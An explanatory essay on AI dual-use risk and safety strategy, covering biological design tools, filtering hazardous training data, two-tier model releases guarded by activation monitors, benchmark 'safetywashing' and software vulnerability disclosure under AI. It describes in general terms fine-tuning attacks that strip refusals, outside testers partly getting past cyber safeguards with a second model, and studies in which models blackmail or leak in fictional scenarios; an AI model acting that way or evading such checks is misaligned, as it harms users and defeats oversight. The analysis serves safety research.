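*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) describes two ways AI can affect biological risk and attributes them to two kinds of tool. General language models explain existing knowledge in ordinary language. Sandbrink expected them mainly to let more people attempt work that once required specialists. Some past groups that wanted biological weapons failed partly because their staff lacked the necessary skills.

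Biological design tools learn from biological data and propose new proteins or other biological agents. Sandbrink expected them mainly to raise the maximum possible harm, because a sophisticated group might eventually use them to design a pathogen worse than any found in nature. Combining them with language models would be worse still, since it could put the ability to cause that harm within reach of many more people.

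Both kinds of AI model also have protective uses. Sandbrink mentions discovering antibiotics and detecting outbreaks faster. Researchers use design tools to improve the viruses that deliver genes to patients in gene therapy, but Sandbrink warns that methods for improving several traits of a virus at once could also help someone make a weapon.

In an early demonstration from chemistry, Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed in 2022 that an AI tool for discovering drugs could also design plausible new toxic chemicals. Drug developers predict toxicity to avoid it, but someone who wants a poison can use the same predictions. The tool produced only designs, not a weapon, and Sandbrink thought the possible harm from chemical weapons was more limited because they do not spread from person to person.

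The two kinds of tool also need different controls. A few rich companies build the leading language models, so Sandbrink thought controlling access to them might work well. University groups build many of the design tools and publish them openly. For those he put more weight on checking orders at the companies that make synthetic DNA, because a design on a computer is harmless until somebody can make it.

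Sandbrink's division has become less clear since 2023, as general models have improved at specialist work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, a general model released that September, leads on most of the life-science tests run by the company and its partners, including tests of protein design. Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judges, with some uncertainty, that the model can't yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. On that assessment, a general model has already widened access and is closer to raising the ceiling of harm than his categories suggest.

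### Removing hazardous knowledge from the training data

Developers could try to keep a model from learning dangerous facts by leaving them out of its training data. This would be particularly valuable for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it (train it further on material of their choice). After a model's main training, developers usually teach it to refuse dangerous requests, but attackers can often undo this with a few hundred rounds of fine-tuning or fewer.

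O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model lasts longer as a safeguard than training the model to refuse. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from all the data. For the others, a filter searched for documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology.

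The strictest filter deleted every document it flagged, which was 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage. A less strict version used the same filter for the main stage, but in the final stage it passed the flagged documents to a second program trained to distinguish ordinary biology from hazardous material. That reduced the deletions in the final stage to 4.96 per cent. The second program used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train the model, so the extra computation is not much of an obstacle.

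The researchers then gave the models a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models did poorly on it, but their performance in unrelated subjects did not decline. The researchers also attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on relevant biology for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing safeguards.

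However, when the researchers supplied the missing information along with a question, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, helped prevent this. But no combination they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the information.

O'Brien and colleagues used small models and increased the training only until the unfiltered one could answer about half of the test questions, compared with a quarter by guessing. A much larger model might work out missing facts from the biology left in its training data. Filtering may also remove knowledge that defenders need. The researchers chose to delete too much rather than too little, and their list of filter terms included "pathogen". A model trained on little text about pathogens is safer to publish but may be less useful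 to a vaccine researcher. Filtering reduces s only if it removes more of what an attacker needs than of what a defender needs.

Developers of genome models, which learn from DNA sequences instead of text, have tried something similar. The team behind Evo 2, an open-weight model, left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells out of its training data. This filtering is more precise than a list of words allows, because virus genomes are labelled. But public databases contain many of the missing genomes, so someone with the model and suitable computers could try to train it on them.

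Filtering training data seems much less promising for software than for biology. Hazardous biology includes specific facts that a developer can leave out, whereas Mythos Preview's skill at attack came from general programming and reasoning. Removing everything that contributed to that skill would also remove much of what makes the model a good programmer.

### Selling one model under different safeguards

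A company can instead keep the dangerous skill in the model and control who uses it and for what. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and Claude Mythos 5 was for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers and had some safeguards lifted. When a Fable user made a risky request about computer security, biology or chemistry, the system passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

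Anthropic repeated the arrangement in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical parameters. To guard against cyber misuse of Fable, a simple detector monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags anything that seems related to computer security. A second AI model then examines the flagged conversations and helps determine which to block. On most of Anthropic's services, Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests.

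The difference between the versions is large. With the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a full working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts in a test based on Firefox flaws. Anthropic did not publish separate cyber scores for Fable 5.1, because the safeguards blocked the tests so consistently that its results were nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8. In terms of the earlier calculation, the company has improved the model for selected defenders while giving everybody else little new help with attack.

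Anthropic also tries to separate attack from defence within a single skill. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled programs, the machine-readable form that companies ship to customers. The reasoning is that a program's owner has the source code, while an attacker often has only the compiled version. The rule is sensible for commercial software, but it protects open-source software such as Linux or OpenBSD much less, because anyone can download the source code.

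Outside testers found the safeguards strong but imperfect. One company spent about 74 hours trying to get exploits for known flaws out of Fable 5.1 and never got a complete one from that model alone. In four sessions, the testers got a working exploit, but only with help from a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects weaker models could have produced comparable results unaided. It describes breaking through the safeguards as "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

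The safeguards also hinder defenders. They stop some harmless work, though less than Fable 5's did at launch, and they block some legitimate searches for flaws in compiled programs. When Anthropic released the pair, it had not yet opened Mythos 5.1's full cyber abilities to vetted security specialists through its verification programme, and it directed them to another model in the meantime. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* similarly warned that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than the company ultimately intended, including for defensive work.

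These safeguards depend on the company keeping the model on its own computers. If somebody steals the parameters, or the company publishes them, anyone with a copy can run the model without the detectors or the second AI model. Filtering the training data would still give some protection against misuse, so a developer has reason to use both methods for knowledge that defenders rarely need.

### Pathogen research has the same problem

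The US biodefence programme couldn't separate defensive work from offensive work either, yet research on dangerous germs has still produced useful drugs and vaccines. So dual use alone is a weak objection to differential development for AI.

AI and pathogen research differ in what reaches the public. Patients receive a vaccine, while the germs and much of the practical skill stay in the laboratory. A dose of a messenger-RNA vaccine contains nothing that could start an outbreak. Selling access to a general AI model is more like selling use of the laboratory, because customers can apply the model's skills to problems they choose. Improvements in AI also apply more widely, since better reasoning in a general model can help with software, biology and chemistry at once, whereas work on one germ mostly concerns that germ and its relatives.

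Exploits are also easier to use than knowledge about a pathogen. Someone who understands a pathogen still has to grow and spread it, and both are hard in practice. An exploit is already working software, although whoever runs it may still have to reach the target and avoid detection.

AI is easier to control than pathogen research in one respect. Nobody can take back a dangerous finding once a journal has published it, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can inspect each request and change the rules overnight. The company loses this control if it publishes the model's parameters.

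Defenders can get much of the separation they need between attack and defence by distributing a model's output instead of the model itself. Anthropic does this with Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code and suggest corrections for a person to review. All Claude Enterprise customers can use it, but Anthropic gives only vetted users direct access to the model. A corrected program protects the people who run it without giving them any new ability to attack others, though an attacker may learn something from the correction.

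Memory-safe languages offer the same kind of protection, and a finding by Mythos Preview provides a small test of it. Carlini and colleagues report that the model found a memory flaw in a program that manages virtual machines, the simulated computers on which most cloud services run. The program is written in a memory-safe language but has to use some unsafe operations because it works directly with the hardware. The flaw was in one of those operations, and Mythos Preview could not turn it into a working exploit.

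## Safety research can also make AI more capable

Using an AI model to fix software protects people without changing the model. Alignment research changes the model itself, so it is a safety technology, like the concrete containment building around a nuclear reactor. The building traps radioactive material after an accident, but it doesn't get more power out of the uranium or help anyone make a bomb.

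Alignment is much harder to separate from the rest of the product. An AI system that ignores instructions would be dangerous in charge of a power grid, and it would also be bad at answering email. A method that makes it follow instructions more reliably helps with both problems, and customers will pay for a system that answers email well.

Alignment research can speed up AI in two ways. It can make models better at ordinary tasks, and it can make them acceptable to customers, journalists and governments, which brings in money that companies spend on more powerful models. Reactor safeguards also make reactors commercially viable, because regulators would not license a reactor without them, but they do not increase its output.

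### Training from human feedback

The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers show people several answers from a model and ask which is best. They train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the first model until it gives answers that the second one rates highly.

According to Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano began developing RLHF in the mid-2010s. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, and RLHF made ChatGPT far more polite. ChatGPT became one of the fastest-adopted consumer products in history, and its success helped start a very expensive race towards superintelligence.

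Nobody can say how much later that race would have begun without RLHF. Companies wanted models that followed instructions, so somebody would probably have developed a similar method for profit. But alignment researchers developed it first and may have started the race earlier. In the researchers' defence, companies have mostly used RLHF as intended, to train complicated human preferences into models. Christiano published an essay on its impact in 2023, and AI safety researchers argued about it at length.

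### Nielsen's case against alignment as the main goal

Nielsen concludes from this history that people worry too much about whether a superintelligence will escape human control and too little about the power it will give to whoever uses it. His main fear is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy technology that could kill most of humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but he expects superintelligence to make such discoveries much faster.

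An aligned model might refuse dangerous requests. Nielsen doubts that such refusals would protect anyone for long, because armed forces, open-source groups and idealists who dislike restrictions will build their own models, often with the same techniques. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning made an open model far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic pathogen. Nielsen compares the problem to fire safety, which requires much more than making matches safe.

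On this view, alignment work reduces some risks but also means that many people will have dangerously capable AI sooner. Companies pay for it because it helps them sell products, so Nielsen calls it "market-supplied safety". They don't have the same commercial reason to pay for laws, institutions and defences outside the companies. He advises anyone choosing what to work on to ask whether it will make AI companies more powerful or build capacity elsewhere. He believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he adds that he has never hoped so desperately to be wrong.

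Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's, raised the possibility that a single AI system comes to dominate the world. Everything would then depend on that system's goals, so alignment would be the right aim after all. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be only part of what safety requires, and that companies will pay for it anyway. He suspects that alignment work has so far brought such a system closer but also made it less likely to arise at all.

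Nielsen's own earlier notes suggest a better reply. In 2024 Nielsen observed that markets supply safety well when customers suffer the harm at once and can see its cause. After three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed within a year, rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer planes. Markets do badly when the harm is slow or hard to measure, or when it falls on somebody else. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to fix a rude chatbot, which customers notice at once, but much less reason to pay for research on a model that behaves well in every test and pursues its own goals years later. Such a model could also do great harm without any new weapon if people had already put it in charge of robots and infrastructure.

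The argument is also in tension with itself, because if companies will pay for alignment anyway, one more alignment researcher makes little difference to how fast AI advances. That researcher may be wasting effort but does little harm. The charge of harm better fits early work, such as RLHF, done before companies have seen an idea's value. Nielsen accepts that a safe superintelligence would have to be aligned, so the dispute is mostly about what the next researcher should work on.

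### Safety scores that rise with capability

To favour safety research over capability research, a funder must be able to tell them apart. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether the standard measures make this possible. They took 26 chat models and combined the results of 12 general tests, covering areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into one capability score per model. That score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

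For comparison, the general tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. The table gives some of the safety benchmark results, all scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts; researchers use it to study how people could supervise superhuman AI. | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations. | 0.82 |
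| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions. | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives helpful answers in conversation. | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike in decisions such as loans. | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists attempts to get round its restrictions. | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harm and power-seeking in text adventure games. | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the answer the user prefers. | −0.67 |
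| WMDP, biology section | It lacks knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. | −0.88 |

About half the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied were closely tied to general capability. A company could raise its scores on these by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety. They call this "safetywashing", and contrast it with ordinary computing, where it is much easier to tell improvements in speed from improvements in security.

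Their analysis of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, shows how the mixing happens. One popular measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between stated confidence and what happened, so lower is better. It is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + average of p(1 − p)

Here p is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence. A model that is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 95 per cent confident and right 95 per cent of the time. But the first has a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, where lower is better. The second looks about five times better on a supposed safety measure only because it knows more. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of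 calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

These correlations show that more capable models get higher safety scores, not that safety research makes models more capable, which is Nielsen's worry. A benchmark could track capability closely even if the research behind it did nothing to improve capability. Ren and colleagues also concluded that "alignment theory", which sets research priorities by reasoning from distant risks, is counterproductive, but their data can't support a conclusion that strong. The theorists fear that a future system would turn on its operators, and votes for the more helpful of two chatbots provide very little evidence about that.

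Later studies support the basic finding with more models, but complicate it. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of them for the main analysis. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour matched scores on capability tests more closely than scores on other tests of the same property. In one bias test, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must then answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the passage, but a model might choose John either because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

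Desai and colleagues found two clear exceptions. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at accepting harmless ones, so general capability did not explain both. They also found that how a test is graded can matter more than its subject. This may explain some of the 2024 pattern, but it can't explain all of it. An AI model grades MT-Bench, while most of the capability tests have fixed answers, yet MT-Bench scores still correlated closely with capability scores.

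The evidence is more mixed for agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 22 models and measured their capability with two knowledge tests. Scores on these tests had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, but only 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks. The correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44, meaning that more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse. Adding more models weakened this correlation to −0.16, but the uncertainty is large enough that the change may be due to chance. Models with similar scores from different developers also differed in safety, which suggests that developers' choices matter but doesn't prove it.

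All of these tests are narrow. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of about 210 benchmarks, found that 68 per cent rely on a single exchange with a model. Such a test could easily miss a fault that appears only over a long task.

### The tech tree

A safety score also leaves out what other people will do with a piece of research. Some alignment researchers think about this with a "tech tree", the diagram in strategy games that shows which inventions unlock others. Some branches lead to safe AI and others to unsafe AI. Some people explore them for profit, some out of curiosity, and some because they want to reach any powerful AI as soon as possible. Whether it is good to unlock an invention depends on which branches it opens and who will hurry to pursue them.

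Suppose a researcher makes models more robust to unusual inputs because a later alignment method will need this. A company can use the same result to sell AI agents for work that was previously too unpredictable for them, without ever adopting the alignment method. The research would have been harmless if the method had already existed. Nielsen (2024) makes a similar point about missile shields in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, where their effect on risk depends on whether they arrive before or after many countries have long-range missiles.

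On this account, a simple ratio of safety to capability can mislead. A method that makes existing chatbots 5 per cent better may matter less than a smaller advance that makes a new kind of agent possible. Few of the thousands of papers on capability concern the particular problems of very powerful AI, so an alignment researcher's contribution to these problems can be a large share of the total, even if the researcher assumes that one more paper makes no difference.

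Researchers have to guess what a project will lead to, and someone who wants to pursue it can usually imagine it leading to something good.

### Advanced AI as the protective technology

If powerful AI is the best defence against other dangers, speeding it up could be an advantage. Bostrom's 2002 case for promoting superintelligence depends on whether it arrives before nanotechnology. A superintelligence could help defend against nanotechnology, but he thought that getting nanotechnology first would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence.

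Nielsen objects that superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders, which would make the situation worse. Facing superintelligence later would also leave more time for alignment research, which weakens Bostrom's point that humanity must face it eventually. Still, Nielsen thinks it at least plausible that differential development will need superintelligence, and has suggested founding a company to use it for that purpose.

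Similar claims are common among people who build AI. In 2025 Nielsen described a view he often hears, that superintelligence is inevitable, so people who care about safety should work on alignment and let AI help with the rest. Carlini and colleagues make a narrower prediction, that language models will eventually favour defenders in computer security. Their prediction is easier to check because people can count the flaws that defenders fix before anyone exploits them, while no comparable record exists for policy advice from a superintelligence.

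### Safety work with low spillover

Removing dangerous abilities from a model has the least direct spillover into its other capabilities. Filtering hazardous biology out of the training data, for example, is not meant to make a model better at anything. Testing for dangerous abilities is similar, since a test adds nothing to a model unless someone trains on it. Test results may even slow a release, as they did when they showed Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits.

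Work on sycophancy and jailbreaks also looks fairly separable from capabilities research, because making models bigger has not reliably fixed either problem. But this work can still make AI easier to sell. For example, a bank is more likely to buy an AI agent that strangers can't talk into breaking its rules.

Spillover is probably highest for training on human preferences and for supervision methods that researchers judge by accuracy on hard exam questions. A developer can check for direct spillover by measuring a model's safety and general capability before and after applying a method. Commercial spillover depends on how investors and rival companies respond, which no test of a model will measure. Work on laws, institutions and defences outside the AI companies avoids most spillover, but the people doing it increasingly use the companies' models, and Nielsen says he struggles with this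 in his own work.

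## Disclosing flaws: what works for software and not for AI

Publishing a protective advance can also help attackers. Computer security has a settled way of handling this, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to fix it, and then publishes the details. In 2019 AI researchers borrowed both the practice and the arguments for it.

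In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text. The company held back the trained parameters of the larger versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It released the model in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security.

Critics used the same vocabulary to argue for openness. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study the threat. The team published its code, shared the parameters of the larger versions with researchers who asked by email, and made them public some months later. It reasoned that malicious people could easily build their own model, that defenders need to understand an attack, and that secrecy is poor protection. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised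 OpenAI by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When he published his own team's model, he accepted that there were dangers but saw them as a reason for more openness.

Two master's students at Brown University recreated GPT-2 and published their version to show that holding it back was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that software researchers often wait about a month before disclosing a flaw, while OpenAI was holding GPT-2 back for several. OpenAI published the full model that November.

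*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that AI researchers adopted the conclusions of computer security along with its vocabulary. Disclosing flaws often makes software safer, but the reasons may not apply to AI.

### Who gains from a publication

Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. It helps attackers little if they can't use the knowledge, or if they would have discovered it themselves or heard it from one another anyway. Some papers contain everything needed for an attack, while others are useless without money, skill and further knowledge. Publication therefore most helps people of middling ability, who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. They call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

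The zone depends on what researchers publish. A scientific insight mostly helps skilled groups that would have fallen just short of it on their own. Working code helps groups with less skill, and trained parameters help people who can't afford to train a model. A researcher can release one of these and withhold the others.

Researchers often justify publishing by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because every group could use it to excuse itself. They tell researchers to ask which decision they would want their whole field to make. The rule is reasonable as ethics, but it doesn't predict what the field will do. Once the Brown students had published their copy, OpenAI's restraint gave much less protection.

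Publishing a flaw helps defenders only if it tells them something new. A warning about one hidden flaw among thousands does this, but defenders already know about obvious misuses. A remedy must also exist, and people must adopt it. A small change may be enough, or the weakness may lie in the foundations of the system and be harder to fix. The owner of a website can protect every visitor with one change, whereas some remedies require millions of people to act.

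The framework covers only security. Open research has many other benefits, so publishing work that helps attackers more than defenders might still be worthwhile.

### A software bug, a master key and a centrifuge

Nearly every consideration favors disclosing a software bug. Attackers have a fair chance of finding it themselves, because finding a bug is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw, and many computers install it automatically. Publishing the details after a short delay therefore gives attackers little help.

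Disclosure works less well for physical locks. Many offices, hotels and blocks of flats use a system in which one master key opens every door. In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze showed how to work out the master key from a single ordinary key. He knew of no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys, which people find useful. Any fix would also have required changing the locks by hand, building by building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, though he had followed the customs of computer security.

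Research on uranium enrichment is the worst case for disclosure. Publishing it in the 1960s would have helped countries such as India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities but hardly helped them protect their own. There is no adequate defence against a nuclear bomb, and a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build a stronger bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that a few basic facts, such as the size of the explosion, are useful for civil defence, and that a country with its own bombs may deter an attack.

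### Why they expected AI misuse to be harder to patch

On this account, much AI misuse is closer to the master key than to the software bug. AI automates things that normally require a person, so criminals can use it in place of a person wherever people deal with one another. Shevlane and Dafoe's main example is a fraud in which criminals imitated the voice of a company's chief executive over the telephone. The criminals exploited the habit of treating a familiar voice as proof of identity, which is deeply ingrained and otherwise useful. Some researchers proposed warning the public about machine-written text, but people who follow such a warning may also stop believing true information.

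Automatic detection might help, but Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that it would be enough. Attackers can adapt their systems to evade a detector. When the Grover team discarded the fake articles that its own detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector was trained on many of them. Detecting cloned voices might also require monitoring everyone's calls, paying for a lot of computing and tolerating false alarms.

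They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. The voice example has held up well. In early 2024, a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm, paid about $25 million after a video call with AI-made likenesses of colleagues. A company can reduce the danger by requiring staff to confirm large payments through a separate channel. But each company has to adopt the rule, and its employees have to follow it even when someone who sounds like their boss is pressing them to act quickly.

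The contrast with software has held up less well, because people now use AI to find and attack software flaws. This has changed the conditions that made disclosure work for software.

### When many people can find the same bug

An embargo makes sense if nobody else is likely to find the flaw before the vendor repairs it. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that compares claims about AI and software flaws with public records, cites an older estimate that others rediscover about 5.7 per cent of secretly held flaws each year. At that rate, the chance of somebody else finding a particular flaw during a 90-day embargo is about 1.4 per cent.

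Recent cases look very different. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a serious flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. Another researcher, Hyunwoo Kim, negotiated a five-day embargo on a Linux flaw so that distributors could prepare patches together, but others who had independently found the same kind of flaw published it within hours. In *Expanding Transparency*, Google counted 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. Part of that increase may reflect more reports of every kind, so it doesn't give a new rediscovery rate to compare with the old one.

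In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, attackers are now more likely to get the knowledge without anybody publishing it, so secrecy is worth less. Defenders are also more likely to get it, because they can run the models on their own code. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Filippo Valsorda (2026) therefore argues that a confidential report has lost most of its special value. Valsorda, who once led security for the Go programming language, used to teach new colleagues that they owed a prompt answer to anyone who privately reported a flaw. He now thinks the hard part is working out which suspected flaws are real, and that a stranger's report helps little with that.

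Flaws are also being reported faster than people can deal with them. CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, gained 89,749 entries from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Few entries name the tool that found the flaw, so nobody knows how much of the increase is due to AI.

According to Anthropic's published count, by 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of 629 that the projects had patched, or about 12 per cent. Security firms working for Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 of almost 38,000 candidate flaws and judged 94 per cent of the ones they reviewed to be real, so false alarms do not explain most of the gap between flaws reported and flaws patched. Some of the reports were recent, and the projects may not have had time to patch those flaws.

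Maintainers seem more likely to fix a flaw when the report has been vetted first. Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers had fixed about 25 per cent of the flaws that Anthropic reported after outside review and 5 per cent of those it reported directly. Across several programmes, outside maintainers fixed 58 to 94 per cent of the flaws in carefully selected reports but only 5 to 26 per cent of those reported in bulk. One of the bulk programmes, an automatic tester for the Linux kernel, predates language models, so the problem existed before AI made it larger. The programmes also differed in the severity and age of the flaws they reported, which could account for part of the difference.

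Daniel Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, described handling reports of flaws in curl. He maintains curl, a free data-transfer program with many billions of installations. Early AI-written reports were often made up, including the crashes they described. By October 2026, he was getting many good reports. Each takes hours or days to assess, and better reports take longer, but once he has confirmed a flaw, it is usually quick to fix.

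Shevlane and Dafoe were right that patches are often easy to write. They listed the number of people available to find solutions as a separate factor, but their example of a likely defender was Facebook, which had many AI researchers and a large safety budget. Much of the software people rely on is maintained by a few volunteers.

### Shorter deadlines

Several organisations have responded by giving vendors less time. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws, announced the largest change in November 2026 (Help Net Security, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, 2026). Anthropic shortened its deadline for serious bugs days later (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*). GNOME, a project that makes desktop software for Linux, had already shortened its disclosure window in the summer (Help Net Security,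 *AI-generated reports push GNOME to shorten its disclosure window*, 2026).

| Organisation | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days, plus 30 days for users to install a patch released in time | 90 days whether or not a patch exists; 60 days from February 2027; 30 days from January 2028 |
| Anthropic | 90 days | From January 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others |
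| GNOME | 90 days | 30 days for flaws reported from August 2026 |

The Linux kernel's developers go further and immediately disclose any flaw that AI appears to have found, reasoning that attackers probably already know about it. Michael Catanzaro, who tracks security reports for GNOME, thinks this is too harsh on maintainers. As recently as June 2025, OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) set no fixed deadline, partly because the company expected AI to find more complex flaws that would take longer to repair.

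Project Zero no longer gives vendors the extra 30 days because a patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Anand tested this on React, a popular framework for building websites. He compared the code before and after a patch and, with a language model's help, had a working exploit in 30 minutes. Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unrepaired flaws, make them neglect worse flaws that others had reported, and lead some to give up trying. Project Zero is phasing in the change partly for these reasons. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, predicted that maintainers would burn out, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*.

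Public records do not yet show the faster attacks on which the new deadlines are premised. Lbath and colleagues studied flaws that attackers were known to have used within 90 days of publication. In every year from 2022 to 2026, the median gap between a flaw's entry in the CVE catalogue and its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws was between two and five days. Attackers may not be using AI at scale, or they may be using it in ways that the list does not capture.

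Repair times have not changed much either. The Zero Day Initiative gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw, and the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. A median so close to the limit suggests that many vendors work to the deadline. If so, a shorter deadline could speed them up.

A shorter deadline would do less for a project that has too few people to fix its flaws. Suppose maintainers receive 100 valid reports a month, can fix 40, and work only on flaws that are still secret. After the first deadline passes, 60 unrepaired flaws become public every month, whether the deadline is 30 days or 90. A shorter deadline reduces that number only if it leads somebody to fix more flaws. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a more elaborate model of an organisation's connected computers, in which finding flaws faster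 is not enough without the capacity to repair them.

### Flaws in the model itself

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote mostly about weaknesses in society that people could exploit with AI. AI models also have weaknesses, such as susceptibility to jailbreaks. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting such flaws, notes that the existing disclosure system has no precedent for many of them.

In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, about 7 per cent of 4,080 software security fixes did not fully remove the flaw. But a programmer can usually point to the faulty lines and explain why the old attack no longer works. A developer can't do this for a jailbreak, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of parameters. Instead, the developer trains the model on examples of the attack or adds a detector, and then tests whether variations still get through. Good results show that the attack has become harder,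 but they can't show that no variation works. Anthropic did not call Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards unbreakable, despite strong test results.

A company that runs its model on its own computers can deploy a partial fix quickly, because one change reaches every customer. Private reporting therefore makes sense for jailbreaks as well as for software bugs. The case for publishing full details on a fixed date is weaker for jailbreaks, because readers could use the details to look for variations the company has not blocked.

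A developer that has published a model's parameters can release a corrected version, but it can't recall the old copies. People who run flawed software usually have a reason to update it, because the flaw puts them at risk. But when the flaw is that a model will help with malware, attackers would have to install the update themselves, and they have no reason to. Users can also fine-tune the corrected version to remove its refusals.

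Delaying a model's release therefore has a different effect from delaying the disclosure of a software bug. A software embargo ideally ends with a patch, which makes the published details much less dangerous. When OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 ended, the full model could still write fake news, so the months of delay were useful only to the extent that people had prepared for its release.

For software, such preparation can be very effective, more so than Shevlane and Dafoe's general argument suggests. Programmers can patch the bugs a published model finds, even though nobody can patch the model itself. Owners who get a capable model early can search their code before attackers have an equivalent, though users still need time to install the repairs. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified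 flaws between April and July 2026. That figure comes from a survey of some of the partners and doesn't show how many flaws they fixed. In the CVE catalogue, entries that vendors issue for their own software rose 2.8 times in 2026, compared with 1.6 times for entries from outsiders. Lbath and colleagues read this as a sign that owners of code have gained most so far.

Early access to a voice-cloning model would help a bank less than early notice of a software flaw. The bank could use the time to stop accepting a caller's voice as proof of identity, but its customers would still send money to a scammer who sounded like their daughter.

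## Whether defences can be in place before capabilities spread

Early access to a capability helps defenders only if they finish their work before attackers get an equivalent one. The time between those two events is the defence window. For software, the work has three stages. Somebody has to find the flaw, somebody has to fix it, and the people who run the software have to install the fix. Defenders finish in time if

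finding + fixing + installing < defence window

Suppose the window is 17 weeks. For a browser that updates itself, finding flaws might take 2 weeks, fixing them 6 and installing the fixes 1. The total is 9 weeks, which leaves 8 to spare. Finding and fixing flaws in industrial equipment might take just as long, but its operators may wait 26 weeks for a planned shutdown before they install anything. The total is then 34 weeks, twice the window.

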